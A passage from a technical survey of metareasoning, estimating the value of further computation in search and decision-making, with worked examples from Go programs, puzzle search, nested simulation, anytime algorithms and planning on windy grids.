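Hay and colleagues' main approximation is the "blinkered" estimate. To value a computation on some option, the searcher assumes that it can do any number of later computations on that option but none on the others, so the other estimates stay fixed. The other options then matter only through the best estimate among them, which takes the place of the known 0.7. A searcher with 25 options solves 25 small problems like the one in the table. It can also solve them in advance for a grid of known values (129 in the experiments) and look up the answers.

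The blinkered estimate is never lower than the one-step estimate and never higher than the true value. It is exact for options A and B, since there is only one option to simulate. It is too low when the choice can change only after computations on two options. Suppose a leader at 0.60 could move to 0.55 or 0.65, and a rival at 0.50 could move to 0.42 or 0.58, each with equal probability. Neither computation alone can change the choice, so the blinkered estimate is zero for both. Together they change it one time in four, when the leader falls and the rival rises, for a gain of 0.03. A searcher that examined the leader first, and the rival only if the leader fell, would come out ahead on average if each computation subtracted less than 0.005 from its utility.

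Hay and colleagues tested the rules on 25 options, each with a success rate drawn at random. They scored each rule by how far its final choice fell short of the best option, plus a penalty for each simulation. Across 1,000 trials and a wide range of penalties, the blinkered rule did best of the rules they compared. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached a state in which no single simulation could change the choice.

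### Bounds that need no distribution

The blinkered estimate still requires a prior, and a program for the board game Go has no obvious one. This is where the upper bounds of Hay and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, come in. One of them limits the gain from N more samples of an option. Let the leader's average result be L, and let the option have an average of x over n samples so far. Even if every new sample returned the maximum of 1, the option's average could exceed L by at most N(1 − L)/n. The program multiplies this by a bound on the probability of overtaking the leader at all, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded samples can stray. The result is

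gain ≤ (2N(1 − L)/n) × exp(−1.37 (L − x)² n)

A similar expression covers the leader. The bound can be very loose: with L = 0.6, x = 0.5, n = 20 and N = 100 it is about 3, although no gain could exceed 0.4. It tightens quickly with more samples, and at n = 400 it is about 0.000008 per sample. The ranking it gives is more useful than its value. In tests with 25 options and fixed budgets of 200 to 2,000 samples, averaged over 10,000 trials, sampling by this bound was always considerably better than the bandit rule UCB1.

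For Go they modified Pachi, a strong program of the time that searches by playing out simulated games. Pachi normally uses UCT, which applies UCB1 at every position in the tree. The new version used the value bound only to choose among the program's immediate moves. It kept UCT below that, where sampling is meant to estimate a position's value rather than to choose a move. It stopped sampling when the bound per sample fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves.

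The two versions played 1,000 games at each setting on a 9×9 board, with 5,000 to 15,000 simulations per move. With a threshold of one in a million, the new version almost always had the better record, and it won 64% of games at 10,000 simulations per move. The sampling error on that figure is about 1.5 percentage points, too small to explain the advantage. But 64% is the best result from a range of settings, at a threshold chosen by calibration, so a new test might give a slightly lower figure.

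The advantage was smaller at both ends of the range. With few simulations, stopping early led to bad moves, and with many, the saved simulations added little to later moves. The test does not show how much of the advantage came from choosing simulations well and how much from saving them. It also uses a bandit rule in the interior of the tree, even though that is where leaves matter in combination.

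### Valuing a leaf by what comes later

Baum and Smith dealt with the whole tree. Instead of MGSS2's normal distributions, they gave each leaf a short list of possible future values with a probability for each, so its cumulative distribution is a step function. To get these lists, they proposed having a program play many games, record how much its value for each position changed with deeper search, and group the results by type of position.

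Staircases are easy to combine exactly if the leaves are independent. The probability that the best of several moves is worth at most v is the product of the probabilities that each move is worth at most v. Suppose a program has three moves, each with two equally likely future values:

- A will turn out to be worth 0.5 or 0.7.
- B will turn out to be worth 0.4 or 0.6.
- C will turn out to be worth 0.3 or 0.45.

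The best of the three moves is worth 0.5 with probability 1/4, 0.6 with probability 1/4 and 0.7 with probability 1/2, which averages 0.625. The program would now choose A, with an estimate of 0.6, so resolving all three moves would gain 0.025 on average. Resolving only one gains nothing, because A would at worst fall to 0.5 and tie with B, B would at best rise to 0.6 and tie with A, and C always stays well below 0.6.

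The value of all future expansion is 0.025, which is the value of perfect information under the program's own model. Baum and Smith judge a leaf by its **expected step size**, the average amount by which resolving the leaf would change this value, whether up or down. If A turns out to be worth 0.7, the value drops to zero because nothing further is worth learning, and if A turns out to be worth 0.5, equal to B's estimate, the value doubles to 0.05. The change is 0.025 either way, so A's expected step size is 0.025. B's is also 0.025. C's is zero, so the program can ignore C.

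The method uses the absolute size of the change because increases and decreases would otherwise cancel. Farquhar shows that the average signed change equals minus the one-step gain, so using it would bring back the original problem. The justification for counting both directions is that a decrease brings the program closer to a safe decision, while an increase shows that the decision is less settled than it seemed. This is plausible, but the step size then measures importance rather than gain in utility. Frank, who otherwise considered the method the high point of the field, was inclined to call this its weakest part.

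As a further approximation, the method adds up the importance of separate leaves, although Baum and Smith proved by counterexample that no additive measure can be exact. It also assumes that expanding a leaf settles its value completely. To save time, the program expands a fixed fraction of the leaves in each round, which they called a "gulp", and only then recalculates. Frank reports that for chess this makes growing the tree take about 2.2 times as long as evaluating the final tree once. The program stops when the value of all future expansion is less than the value of the time needed for the next round alone, so it tends to search too long, whereas the one-step rule stops too soon.

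### Puzzles and grids

Farquhar applied these ideas to single-player problems and tested them on the 8-puzzle and 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a tray until they are in order, and on route-finding across 10×10 and 100×100 grids with random travel costs. The program searched for a while, made one move, and repeated the process. He measured the error of a move by how much longer it made the best remaining solution.

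He first tested whether the estimates predicted decision quality by comparing each one, on 3,000 instances of the 8-puzzle, with the actual error of the move the program would have made. The one-step value was always zero, so it predicted nothing. The expected step size of the best single leaf was also a poor predictor. The value of all further computation did better, rising smoothly with the actual error, but it was noisy and consistently too high. One likely cause is that he built his distributions from the true distances to the goal, which assumes that further search would reveal those distances exactly.

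Even a noisy estimate helped the program decide when to stop. Farquhar divided the value of all further computation by the number of leaves with a non-zero step size, and ended the search when the result fell below the cost of one expansion. This rule and closely related ones matched the decision quality of a fixed search budget with less search. They needed up to 20% less on the 8-puzzle, about half as much on the grids, and a fifth as much or less on the 15-puzzle.

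Complete programs, which combined the new estimates with the stopping rule and a way to avoid going in circles, gave mixed results against a depth-limited version of A*. On the grids, they needed at most half as many expansions as A* for solutions of the same quality, and at most a tenth as many when high quality was required. On the 8-puzzle they saved at most 50% of the expansions, and on the 15-puzzle they needed at least twice as many as A*. These figures count only expansions, not the time spent calculating the estimates.

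The quality of the rough distance estimates seems to explain the pattern better than the method's independence assumption does. On the grids, the estimates were about five times too low and led A* into dead ends. On the puzzles, they were good enough that simply expanding the most promising leaf was hard to beat. The independence assumption does not explain the pattern, because Farquhar found that the true values of different leaves were less correlated on the 8-puzzle, where the method helped little, than on the small grid, where it helped a lot.

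## Simulating a computation's result before running it

When the one-step integral has no closed form, a program can still estimate the gross gain by imagining results. It needs a belief state that it can sample from and a model of what the computation would return. The recipe is then the same for any distribution:

1. Draw a possible set of true utilities from the belief state, and draw the result that the computation would return if those were the true ones.
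2. Update the belief state as though that result had really come in.
3. Find the option with the highest updated estimate, and record that estimate.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times and average the recorded estimates.
5. Subtract the leading option's present estimate.

The results in step 1 have to come from a model that takes little compute to run. If a Go program played out a whole game to predict the result of that playout, it would already have done the computation whose value it was trying to estimate.

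In the earlier example with a leader at 0.6, a rival at 0.5 and s = 0.2, the normal closed form gives a gain of 0.040. The recipe estimates the same gain with a standard error of 0.008 after 100 draws and 0.0008 after 10,000. The formula is the better tool in this example, but the recipe also handles cases where the formula fails, such as skewed distributions or options with correlated estimates.

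Simulation also works for plans of several computations. Thirty computations with two possible results each have more than a billion possible sequences of results, too many to list. Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, used Monte Carlo sampling to value long sequences of observations that are each only weak evidence.

### Simulation inside simulation

If r is the result of computation C, the recipe estimates

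G(C | b) = E( maxᵢ E(Uᵢ | b, r) ) − maxᵢ E(Uᵢ | b)

The first term is an expectation of a maximum of expectations. The outer expectation, which step 4 handles, is over possible results. The inner ones are the updated estimates of the options, and step 3 assumes that the program can look them up, which often isn't possible. If the updated belief state has no simple form, the program has to estimate each option's value with another simulation, sampling worlds consistent with the imagined result.

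The amount of work grows quickly when each imagined result needs its own samples. In *The Last Expectation*, Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026) estimated the value of measuring a crack in a metal part before deciding whether to repair it. They drew 8,000 samples of the part's properties for each imagined measurement, so one estimate with 100 imagined measurements takes 800,000 samples.

Inner simulation also introduces an error that more outer draws cannot remove. Suppose two options are worth the same, the computation would reveal nothing, and the program estimates each option's worth with a standard error of 0.1. The true gain is zero, but the program takes the larger of the two noisy averages, which is usually too high. The difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.141, so its average size is 0.113, and the larger one exceeds the true worth by half of that on average,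 or 0.056. Averaging over a million imagined results only brings the estimated gain closer to 0.056. With ten tied options, the false gain is 0.154.

The table shows how the error depends on N, the number of inner samples per option, when a single simulated payoff has a standard deviation of 1. The useless computation is the one just described, and the useful one is from the earlier example, with the leader's worth known exactly.

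| Inner samples N | Useless computation (true gain 0) | Useful computation (true gain 0.040) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| 400 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| 1,600 | 0.014 | 0.040 |

With 100 inner samples, the program would run the useless computation first. The noise inflates s in the normal formula, so a badly estimated option looks like one that the computation could change a lot.

Quadrupling N halves the error for the tied options but cuts it to about a quarter for the useful computation. The second error shrinks faster because noise matters only when the options end up close together, and most imagined results of the useful computation leave one option clearly ahead.

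A program can bracket the true gain by splitting the inner samples, using one half to choose an option and the other half to estimate that option's value. For the tied options, this estimate averages zero, which is the true gain. For the useful computation with N = 100, it is 0.026, which is too low because the program sometimes chooses the wrong option. The true gain of 0.040 lies between 0.026 and the 0.048 in the table.

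### What accuracy costs

A program that draws N inner samples for each of T simulated results simulates N × T payoffs in total. *Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature* (Chen, Naslidnyk and Briol, 2025) compares how this total grows as the permitted error Δ shrinks. The last column ignores constant factors.

| Method | Growth | Payoffs for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Nested simulation, worst case | Δ⁻⁴ | 100 million |
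| Nested simulation, favourable case | Δ⁻³ | 1 million |
| Nested simulation with evenly spread points | Δ⁻²·⁵ | 100,000 |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | Δ⁻² | 10,000 |

In the favourable case, the best division is T = 1/Δ² simulated results with N = 1/Δ inner samples for each, so for an error of 0.01 the program should simulate 10,000 results and draw 100 inner samples for each. Chen and colleagues measured a growth exponent of 2.97 on a financial problem that contains a maximum, so a maximum does not necessarily lead to the worst case.

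Multilevel Monte Carlo begins with a rough estimate that uses many imagined results and very few inner samples for each. This takes little computation, but the estimate is badly biased. The next level estimates only the correction. For each imagined result, the program computes the maximum once from a doubled set of inner samples and once from half of that set, then averages the difference across imagined results. The two maximums differ little because they share samples, so a few imagined results are enough to estimate the difference. Each further level doubles the inner samples and quarters the number of imagined results, so it needs half the work of the level before. The corrections remove the bias step by step, and the total work stays within a fixed multiple of the first level's. However, the predicted growth rate appears only with very large samples, and the user has to choose the starting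 level and the number of samples at each level.

Chen and colleagues' method, nested kernel quadrature, replaces the plain averages with weighted ones. The weights depend on where the samples fell and on an assumption that payoffs vary smoothly. They tested it on a health economics problem with two treatments, estimating the value of measuring two uncertain quantities while seventeen others stay unknown. Their method had a lower error than nested simulation and multilevel Monte Carlo when each computed the same number of payoffs. The maximum in the formula breaks the smoothness assumption behind their proof, so the proof does not cover this result. In an artificial problem, the method's advantage over nested simulation shrank as they added uncertain quantities.

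### Regression in place of the inner simulation

Health economists do the same calculation when they decide whether a medical trial is worth running, and they have found ways to do it without the inner simulation. Options A and B from the previous section, where two simulations of B had a gross gain of 0.0167, illustrate the idea.

To estimate that gain, a program draws 10,000 success rates for B and simulates two trials for each. Both trials succeed in about 3,333 of the draws, and the average success rate among those draws is about 0.75, so the program would choose B and gain 0.05 over A's 0.7. The average is about 0.5 when one trial succeeds and about 0.25 when neither does, so in those cases it would keep A. The estimate matches the exact answer, with a standard error of 0.001. The program never updates a belief state, because averaging the draws that produced the same result takes the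 place of an inner simulation.

Most computations return a number on a continuous scale, so no two worlds share a result exactly, and the program has to pool worlds whose results are similar. Budzinski (2023), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Computing Information Value and Information Density*, describes several ways to do so:

- *Blocks.* The program sorts the worlds by result, cuts the list into blocks of equal size, and averages each option's payoff within each block. It takes the highest average in each block, averages those, and subtracts the highest overall average.
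- *Regression.* For each option, the program fits a smooth curve that predicts the payoff from the result, then uses the fitted values as updated estimates.
- *Nearest neighbours.* For each world, the program averages the payoffs of the worlds with the closest results.

All three depend on how widely the program pools. With a single block, the blocks method always gives a gain of zero, because it subtracts the highest overall average from itself. With one world per block, the program picks the best payoff in every world, so the answer is the value of perfect information about all the uncertain quantities at once. Block sizes in between give answers between these two. Strong and Oakley, who devised the method, found that with large samples the estimate stays nearly constant across a wide range of block sizes, and they recommend using the estimate from that range. With small samples there may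 be no such range.

Regression removes the need to choose a block size, but its estimate of the gain can still be wrong. Unlike the bias of nested simulation, the error can go either way. A curve that is too stiff hides real differences between results and makes the estimate too small, while one that follows the noise makes it too large.

Valuing information about ten uncertain inputs by nested simulation, with 1,000 outer and 1,000 inner draws for each input, takes ten million model runs in total. The pooled methods need far fewer because they reuse one set of runs for all ten inputs. A searcher could likewise draw one set of worlds, simulate what each candidate computation would return in each world, and fit the same payoffs against each set of results.

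Results made of many numbers are harder to pool, because few simulated cases match closely on all of them. Budzinski found that his nearest-neighbour estimator needed large samples and very long running times once the information covered more than two inputs. Replacing the neighbourhood averages with a flexible regression made the estimates more reliable and cut the running time enough to handle millions of simulated cases. An earlier comparison by Heath and others had also favoured regression over averaging within blocks of cases.

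*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) uses the same kind of single simulation for data that are only partly informative. It adds the simulated data to the model as another uncertain input, then estimates the value of knowing that input. As the number of data points grows, the estimate rises towards the value of knowing the measured quantity perfectly.

### Draws that never change the choice

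Even with perfect inner estimates, plain sampling wastes most of its outer draws when a computation rarely changes the choice. Friedli and colleagues study a structure that fails if its load exceeds its resistance. Failure has a probability of 0.007 and costs 1,000,000. An engineer can measure the resistance almost exactly before deciding whether to pay for a repair that removes all risk. If the repair costs 250,000, it is worthwhile only when the measurement raises the probability of failure above one quarter, which happens about once in 700 measurements. Most sets of 100 imagined measurements would contain no such case, so they would give an estimated value of zero for measuring.

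Importance sampling draws the influential results more often than they would really occur and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. Friedli and colleagues used half of their 100 draws to fit a statistical model of the failure probability, which they needed to identify the influential results. With six uncertain quantities, the typical error was 122, compared with 398 for an evenly spread sample. Matching that improvement by increasing the number of draws alone would take about ten times as many. But the measurement is worth only about 125, so always estimating zero would have done nearly as well. When the repair was cheaper and the program sampled the measurement directly, evenly spread draws could beat importance sampling. Friedli and colleagues conclude that the best method depends strongly on the problem, and that combining methods is the safest choice.

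One of their improvements needs no extra simulation. In step 5 of the recipe, a program can subtract either the leading option's present estimate, which is the same in every draw, or that option's updated estimate in each draw. These two methods, *fixed* and *matched* subtraction, have the same average but different amounts of noise. Suppose the program is considering a computation on a leader at 0.6, with the runner-up at 0.5 and s = 0.2. One draw has a standard deviation of 0.149 with fixed subtraction and 0.083 with matched subtraction. A weighted average of the two, with about 69% of the weight on matched subtraction, reduces it to 0.055, so fixed subtraction alone needs about seven times as many draws for the same accuracy. Estimating the best weight from the same draws introduces a small bias, which Friedli and colleagues remove by estimating the weight on one half of the draws and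 applying it to the other.

*Efficient Expected Improvement Estimation for Continuous Multiple Ranking and Selection* (Pearce and Branke, 2017) combines simulation with the normal formula. The goal is to find the best option for every set of conditions, such as the best scheduling rule for each state of a factory floor. Testing a rule under one set of conditions also gives information about similar conditions. The normal formula gives the exact gain for any one set of conditions, so only the average over conditions needs sampling. Most of the sampled conditions are too unlike the tested ones to matter, and skipping them cut the computing time significantly with no significant loss in performance. Importance sampling made the method slower because the program could no longer reuse stored calculations.

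### When to estimate again

A search that ranks its computations by value usually recalculates every value after every step. With hundreds of candidates, estimating the values can take longer than running the computations themselves. Sezener compares this to training a neural network, where Newton's method calculates a better step than stochastic gradient descent, but many quick, rough steps often work better than a few good ones.

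Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, apply the theory to the value-of-information estimates themselves. Their program stores the last calculated value of each candidate measurement and treats it as uncertain, with an uncertainty that is zero just after a calculation and grows with every measurement the program makes. A new calculation is worth running only if it might change which measurement comes next, so the normal formula applies again. The gap between a candidate's stored value and the best value among the others replaces the gap between two options, and the standard deviation of the uncertainty, ς, replaces s. Subtracting the cost of one recalculation, c_V, gives the net value W. The program recalculates the value of the candidate with the highest W, repeating until no W is positive.

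Suppose the best measurement has a remembered value of 0.030, two others stand at 0.020 and 0.005, and ς is 0.01 for both. Before subtracting the cost, recalculating the candidate at 0.020 is worth 0.0008, and recalculating the one at 0.005 is worth 0.00002. If a recalculation costs 0.0001, the program recalculates only the candidate at 0.020 and leaves the other alone until its uncertainty has grown. It estimates this growth rate from how much the values changed at earlier recalculations.

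Tolpin and Shimony tested this on finding the maximum of a bumpy mathematical function from noisy measurements, and on choosing two settings for a machine-learning classifier. Over 100 runs of each experiment, they report a significant decrease in computation time with only a slight loss of reward. The saving depended on the problem and on the method of estimating value, and they give no single percentage for it. They derive that computation time falls in proportion to the logarithm of c_V. Even when the program recalculated only a small fraction of the values at each step, it did better than one that made the same number of measurements at random. The program still has to calculate W for every candidate, so the method saves time only when calculating W takes much less time than calculating the value itself, as when the value needs a simulation.

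### Computation after the first move

The method so far values a result by the choice the searcher would make immediately after it. But a game program makes many moves and can compute again between them. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) addresses this in Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating games and growing a tree of the positions it reaches.

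One room has two closed boxes and another has five. Each box holds an unknown sum of money, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A visitor chooses a room and then takes one box. If the visitor can't look inside the boxes, the rooms are equally good, because either gives 50 on average. If the visitor can look after entering, the room with five boxes is better, because taking the largest sum gives 83 on average there and 67 in the room with two.

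The **static value** of a move in a game assumes no further computation after the move, so it is the highest current estimate among the positions the move leads to. Its **dynamic value** assumes that the program will learn the true values of all those positions before it has to choose again, so it is the expected value of the best one. Suppose move X leads to three continuations, each equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.7, and move Y is known to be worth 0.62. The static value of X is 0.5 and its dynamic value is 0.65. X is worth 0.6 if the program can examine one continuation after playing it, and 0.65 if it can examine two. So Y is better if the program can examine at most one continuation, and X is better if it can examine two. Sezener and Dayan prove that the value of a move under any fixed sequence of later computations lies between its static and dynamic values.

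Sezener and Dayan define the value of a simulation as the expected rise in the best move's value, which is fixed subtraction. Hay and colleagues used matched subtraction, which compares the new best move with the old one after the simulation. With static values in a tree, the two can differ. Suppose the leading move has continuations valued at 0.60 and 0.55, every other move is far behind, and a simulation would change the 0.55 to either 0.65 or 0.45. The first move will not change, so matched subtraction gives zero. Fixed subtraction gives 0.025, because half the time the program finds a better second move. Sezener and Dayan count this as an advantage, since a rule based on matched subtraction can stop while useful simulations remain. This advantage is real only if the program has to play both moves without computing in between. Otherwise it could run the same simulation after the first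 move and lose nothing. With dynamic values the two agree, because a dynamic value already includes what later computations will reveal.

Static values take little computation. If the estimates are normal and independent, the closed form gives the value of a simulation. Dynamic values require the expected maximum of many uncertain numbers, which Sezener and Dayan replace with an upper bound. They choose the simulation that the bound is most sensitive to. This shortcut works directly only when moves have predictable results.

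They compared their rules with four others: UCT, Hay and colleagues' rule, a Bayesian version of UCT, and Thompson sampling, which picks options at random in proportion to the chance that each is best. They tuned every method's settings with the same number of trials. One test allowed at most 128 simulations on a tree with 128 end points, where each choice of left or right succeeds three times in four. When neighbouring end points had similar values, the static rule beat all the others. It was the only Bayesian method in the test that could use this similarity. When the end points were unrelated, it tied with Bayesian UCT, and both beat the rest.

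The other test was peg solitaire on a 4×4 board with nine pegs. The static rule left the fewest pegs when few simulations were allowed. With more simulations, the dynamic rule did as well as Thompson sampling and better than the others. This roughly fits the definitions, since a program with few simulations left has little chance to learn more later. The comparison counts simulations but not the time spent choosing them. Sezener and Dayan acknowledge that their rules may be worth using only when each simulation takes a lot of computation.

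## Extrapolating from a search's own progress

A program can predict the gain from further computation by extrapolating from how fast its answer has improved so far, or from records of earlier runs on similar problems, if its designer has them. This is useful because many programs can't simulate a computation's result, having neither a belief state to sample from nor a model of what the computation would return.

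Extrapolation suits anytime algorithms, which return an answer whenever the user stops them and usually give better answers the longer they run. A typical one starts with a rough delivery route and shortens it by swapping one stretch after another.

### Performance profiles

To build a performance profile, a designer runs the algorithm on many sample problems and records the quality of its answer at regular intervals. The simplest profile gives the probability of each quality level after t units of time. The designer can then pick the running time with the best expected result after subtracting a penalty for the time used. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, call this a fixed allocation. It works well when runs vary little, but it makes no use of information gained during a run.

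They therefore condition the profile on the quality reached so far. The table then holds Pr(qⱼ | qᵢ, Δt), the probability that an answer of quality qᵢ will have quality qⱼ after a further Δt. If U(q, t) is the utility of acting at time t on an answer of quality q, the one-step value of continuing is

Σⱼ Pr(qⱼ | qᵢ, Δt) U(qⱼ, t + Δt) − U(qᵢ, t)

The simplest stopping rule is to run until the expected improvement from one more step no longer exceeds the step's cost. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this rule is optimal if checking it takes negligible time, the expected improvement per step never rises as the answer gets better, and the cost of a step never falls as time passes.

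The second condition often fails. Suppose the current route is worth 0.70 and each search step subtracts 0.03 from the final value. The next step always improves the route to 0.72, and each step after that has an even chance of finding the best route, worth 0.90. The one-step rule stops at 0.70 because the next step adds only 0.02 and subtracts 0.03. But searching until the program finds the best route takes three steps on average, one to reach 0.72 and two more to reach 0.90, so the whole plan is worth 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81.

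Hansen and Zilberstein find the better plan by backward induction, as in the small metalevel problems earlier:

V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), Σⱼ Pr(qⱼ | q, Δt) V(qⱼ, t + Δt) }

The calculation is small because one number, the quality, replaces the whole belief state. With 20 quality levels and 100 time steps, it takes about 40,000 multiplications, and the designer does it once, before the program runs. The weakness is that two runs at the same quality get the same forecast, even if one is improving fast and the other has been stuck for an hour.

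The program also has to measure the quality of its answer. A tour of length 250 may be the best possible for one set of cities and poor for another. The usual measure is the ratio of the tour's length to that of the shortest tour. The shortest length is unknown during the search, but the program can often use a bound on the ratio instead.

### Paying to check

Checking how good the current answer is may itself take computation, so Hansen and Zilberstein include a penalty C for each check. Their policy then specifies both how much longer to run and whether to check or stop at the end of that time.

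In the earlier example of the route worth 0.72, suppose each check subtracts 0.05 from the net value. A program that checks after every step runs two steps and two checks on average, for a net value of 0.74. A program that runs two steps and stops without checking has an expected route value of 0.855 and a net value of 0.795. Checking is worthwhile in this example only if each check subtracts less than 0.0225.

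Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, studied planners for problems that involve chance, where a program must evaluate its whole plan to learn the plan's expected cost. Doing so at every step increased computation by 50% to 100%, and the controller they trained under those conditions always stopped very early.

### Fitting a curve to the run in hand

Building a profile often means solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which can take days or weeks, and any change to the algorithm or the computer makes the profile out of date. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) describes a controller that needs no past runs. Every tenth of a second, it records the quality of the current answer, fits a smooth curve that levels off, and extends the curve into the future. One version of the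 controller stops when the next projected answer isn't worth waiting for, while the other stops only when no later point on the curve is.

They compared these with Hansen and Zilberstein's two rules on tours of 50 to 90 cities. They measured quality during the run by comparing each tour with the shortest network that connects all the cities, since no tour can be shorter than that. The far-sighted curve rule lost 1.1% to 1.6% of the achievable utility, and the far-sighted profile rule lost 1.8% to 3.7%. The one-step rules lost 14% to 37% with the curve and 34% to 57% with the profile.

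A curve fitted to a handful of points can beat a rule that Hansen and Zilberstein proved optimal, because their proof assumes that the profile is exact. A real profile averages over many problems, sorts quality into a few coarse levels, and reflects the load on the computer when the designer built the profile. When a simulated robot planned paths around obstacles, its progress varied so much from one start position to another that even the one-step curve rule beat the profile rule, which looks further ahead.

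Extrapolating from the curve assumes that progress slows down smoothly, but a motion planner may keep the same path for a long time and then find a much shorter one on the other side of an obstacle. A curve fitted while the path stayed the same predicts little or no further improvement.

### Thinking while the world moves

In the methods so far, computing only uses up time. For a drone in the wind or a rover in front of a sandstorm, the situation also changes during the computation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) models this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, their costs, and the probabilities of the states they lead to. One of the actions is to do nothing but think. It has a cost like any other action, and it may also move the agent, as when the wind carries a hovering drone.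 At each step the agent either takes the action its planner currently recommends or thinks for one more step, aiming to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost.

This is a metalevel decision problem in which each state combines the agent's position in the world with the complete internal state of its planner. Lin and colleagues prove that solving it takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end. They prove this by giving an algorithm that runs the planner until it finishes, records every internal state it passes through, pairs each one with every state of the world, and solves the resulting decision process with standard methods.

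Polynomial growth is of little use here, because on a map with 10,000 cells, a planner that takes a million instructions gives 10 billion pairs. The recipe begins by running the planner to the end, and by then the agent has already solved the problem it was deciding whether to think about. Lin and colleagues do not show that every method must do this, but they cannot rule it out without further assumptions about the planner. The recipe also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner will move from one internal state to the next. An agent that doesn't know this has to learn it by trial and error, which takes even longer.

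Deciding how long to plan also leads to an infinite regress. It takes more computation than planning, so the agent has to divide its time between the two. Choosing that division is an even larger decision problem, and solving it well raises the same question again.

Researchers escape the regress by settling for a rule that takes too little computation to need optimising. Hansen and Zilberstein's program looks up its decision in a table prepared beforehand. Lin and colleagues use a rough estimate whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of actions. In both cases the designer judged, outside the formal theory, that the rule saves more computation than it uses.

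### Falling bounds

Their estimate relies on a particular planner, Bounded RTDP, which simulates trips to the goal and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the total cost of each action. It recommends the action with the lowest upper bound. With suitable initial values, the upper bounds never rise, and the expected cost of the recommended plan never exceeds its upper bound.

Lin and colleagues make the one-step assumption that the agent will think once more at most, and then proceed as follows:

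1. For each action, record how far its upper bound fell during the last stretch of thinking.
2. Assume that the next fall will be no larger, and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the last one.
3. Work out the chance that each action will have the lowest bound after the next stretch, and the expected value of that lowest bound.
4. Subtract this from the expected new bound of the action the planner recommends now. The difference is the gross gain.

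Suppose the planner recommends route 1, which has an upper bound of 20 that last fell by 2. Route 2 has an upper bound of 22 that last fell by 6. After one more stretch of search, route 1's bound will be somewhere between 18 and 20, and route 2's somewhere between 16 and 22.

Lin and colleagues tried two versions of step 2. In the first, the falls are independent. Route 2 overtakes route 1 if its fall is at least 2 larger than route 1's, which has a probability of one half. In the second, the program draws a single fraction ρ between 0 and 1, and each bound falls by ρ times its last fall. Route 2 then overtakes route 1 when 6ρ exceeds 2 + 2ρ, which happens when ρ is above one half.

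| | Independent falls | Falls in step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the recommendation changes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average gain if it changes | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Gross gain | 0.78 | 0.50 |

If a stretch of thinking must gain more than 0.6 to be worthwhile, the agent thinks under the first version and acts under the second. The independent version gives the larger figure because it allows for cases where route 2's bound drops by nearly 6 while route 1's hardly moves, though in practice a good stretch of thinking tends to lower both. The difference is starker if the bounds are 20 and 21 and both last fell by 4. If they fall in step, the recommendation can't change and the gain is zero, but if they fall independently, the gain is 0.28.

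With two actions, the gain is smallest when their falls are in step. The second version therefore tends to stop the search too soon, while the first tends to continue it too long if the falls usually go together.

Step 4 measures the gain from route 1's expected new bound of 19, not its current bound of 20. This is the matched subtraction of the previous section. Fixed and matched subtraction give the same gain on average when estimates are sound, but not when they are upper bounds, which are expected to fall. If the bounds fall in step, the expected lowest bound after thinking is 18.5, so the gain is 0.5. Measuring from 20 would give a gain of 1.5, but 1.0 of that would only be the expected fall in route 1's own bound.

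When a state has no recorded fall, the agent thinks by default. When the last fall was zero, the estimate is zero and the agent acts, so it stops too early if the planner needs several stretches to find any improvement. Budd and colleagues left this method out of their 2024 comparison partly because, in their problems, the planner almost always needed more than one stretch to find a first plan, and the agent would have stopped after one.

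### The windy grids

Lin and colleagues tested both versions on grids of 100 by 100 cells, where winds push the agent around. In the first experiments, the agent stayed in place while thinking. To measure how much thinking could help, they divided the expected cost of the agent's rough starting plan by that of the best possible plan. This ratio is an upper limit on the improvement because thinking always adds to the cost.

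| Grid | Starting plan | Best possible plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, with the cost of thinking varied | 1089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Wind, with the cost of acting varied | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Very costly start position | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same, with a helpful wind in the top row | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

They ran each method 1,000 times per setting. The main competing methods were a program that computes for a fixed number of stretches at the start and then never again, and one that computes with a fixed probability at each step. Both depend heavily on the chosen number or probability, and the best value changes from grid to grid.

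On the first grid, the version with falls in step beat the best-tuned rival at every combination of costs, without any tuning. It also beat a stripped-down program that thinks only when it has no record of past falls, so the estimate itself helped. The independent version did less well. On the grid with the costly start, where each step of thinking or moving costs 100 at first and about a tenth of that elsewhere, the in-step version thought once, then moved and did the rest of its planning in safer places. The program that could think only at the start did very badly.

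The method failed on the fourth grid. Winds almost everywhere push the agent away from the goal, so the best policy is to think for one to three stretches and then go. The in-step version did well in many runs. In others it thought a little too long, and the wind carried it to a cell it had never visited. It had no record of falls there, so it thought again by default, and the wind carried it to another new cell. This default, meant to supply missing data, became the main cause of the poor results.

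In the last grid, an eastward wind along the top row gives a stranded agent a way back. The method did much better there, even though the ratio was only 1.8. The ratio describes only the start position, and the extra wind had increased the room for improvement at many other positions.

Since the one-step assumption can undervalue thinking, Lin and colleagues also tried projecting the falls several stretches ahead. The results were poor because each projection started from the previous one and the errors accumulated. Other extrapolations of this kind may have the same problem, since looking further ahead is better in theory but needs a more accurate model than one recent fall can provide.

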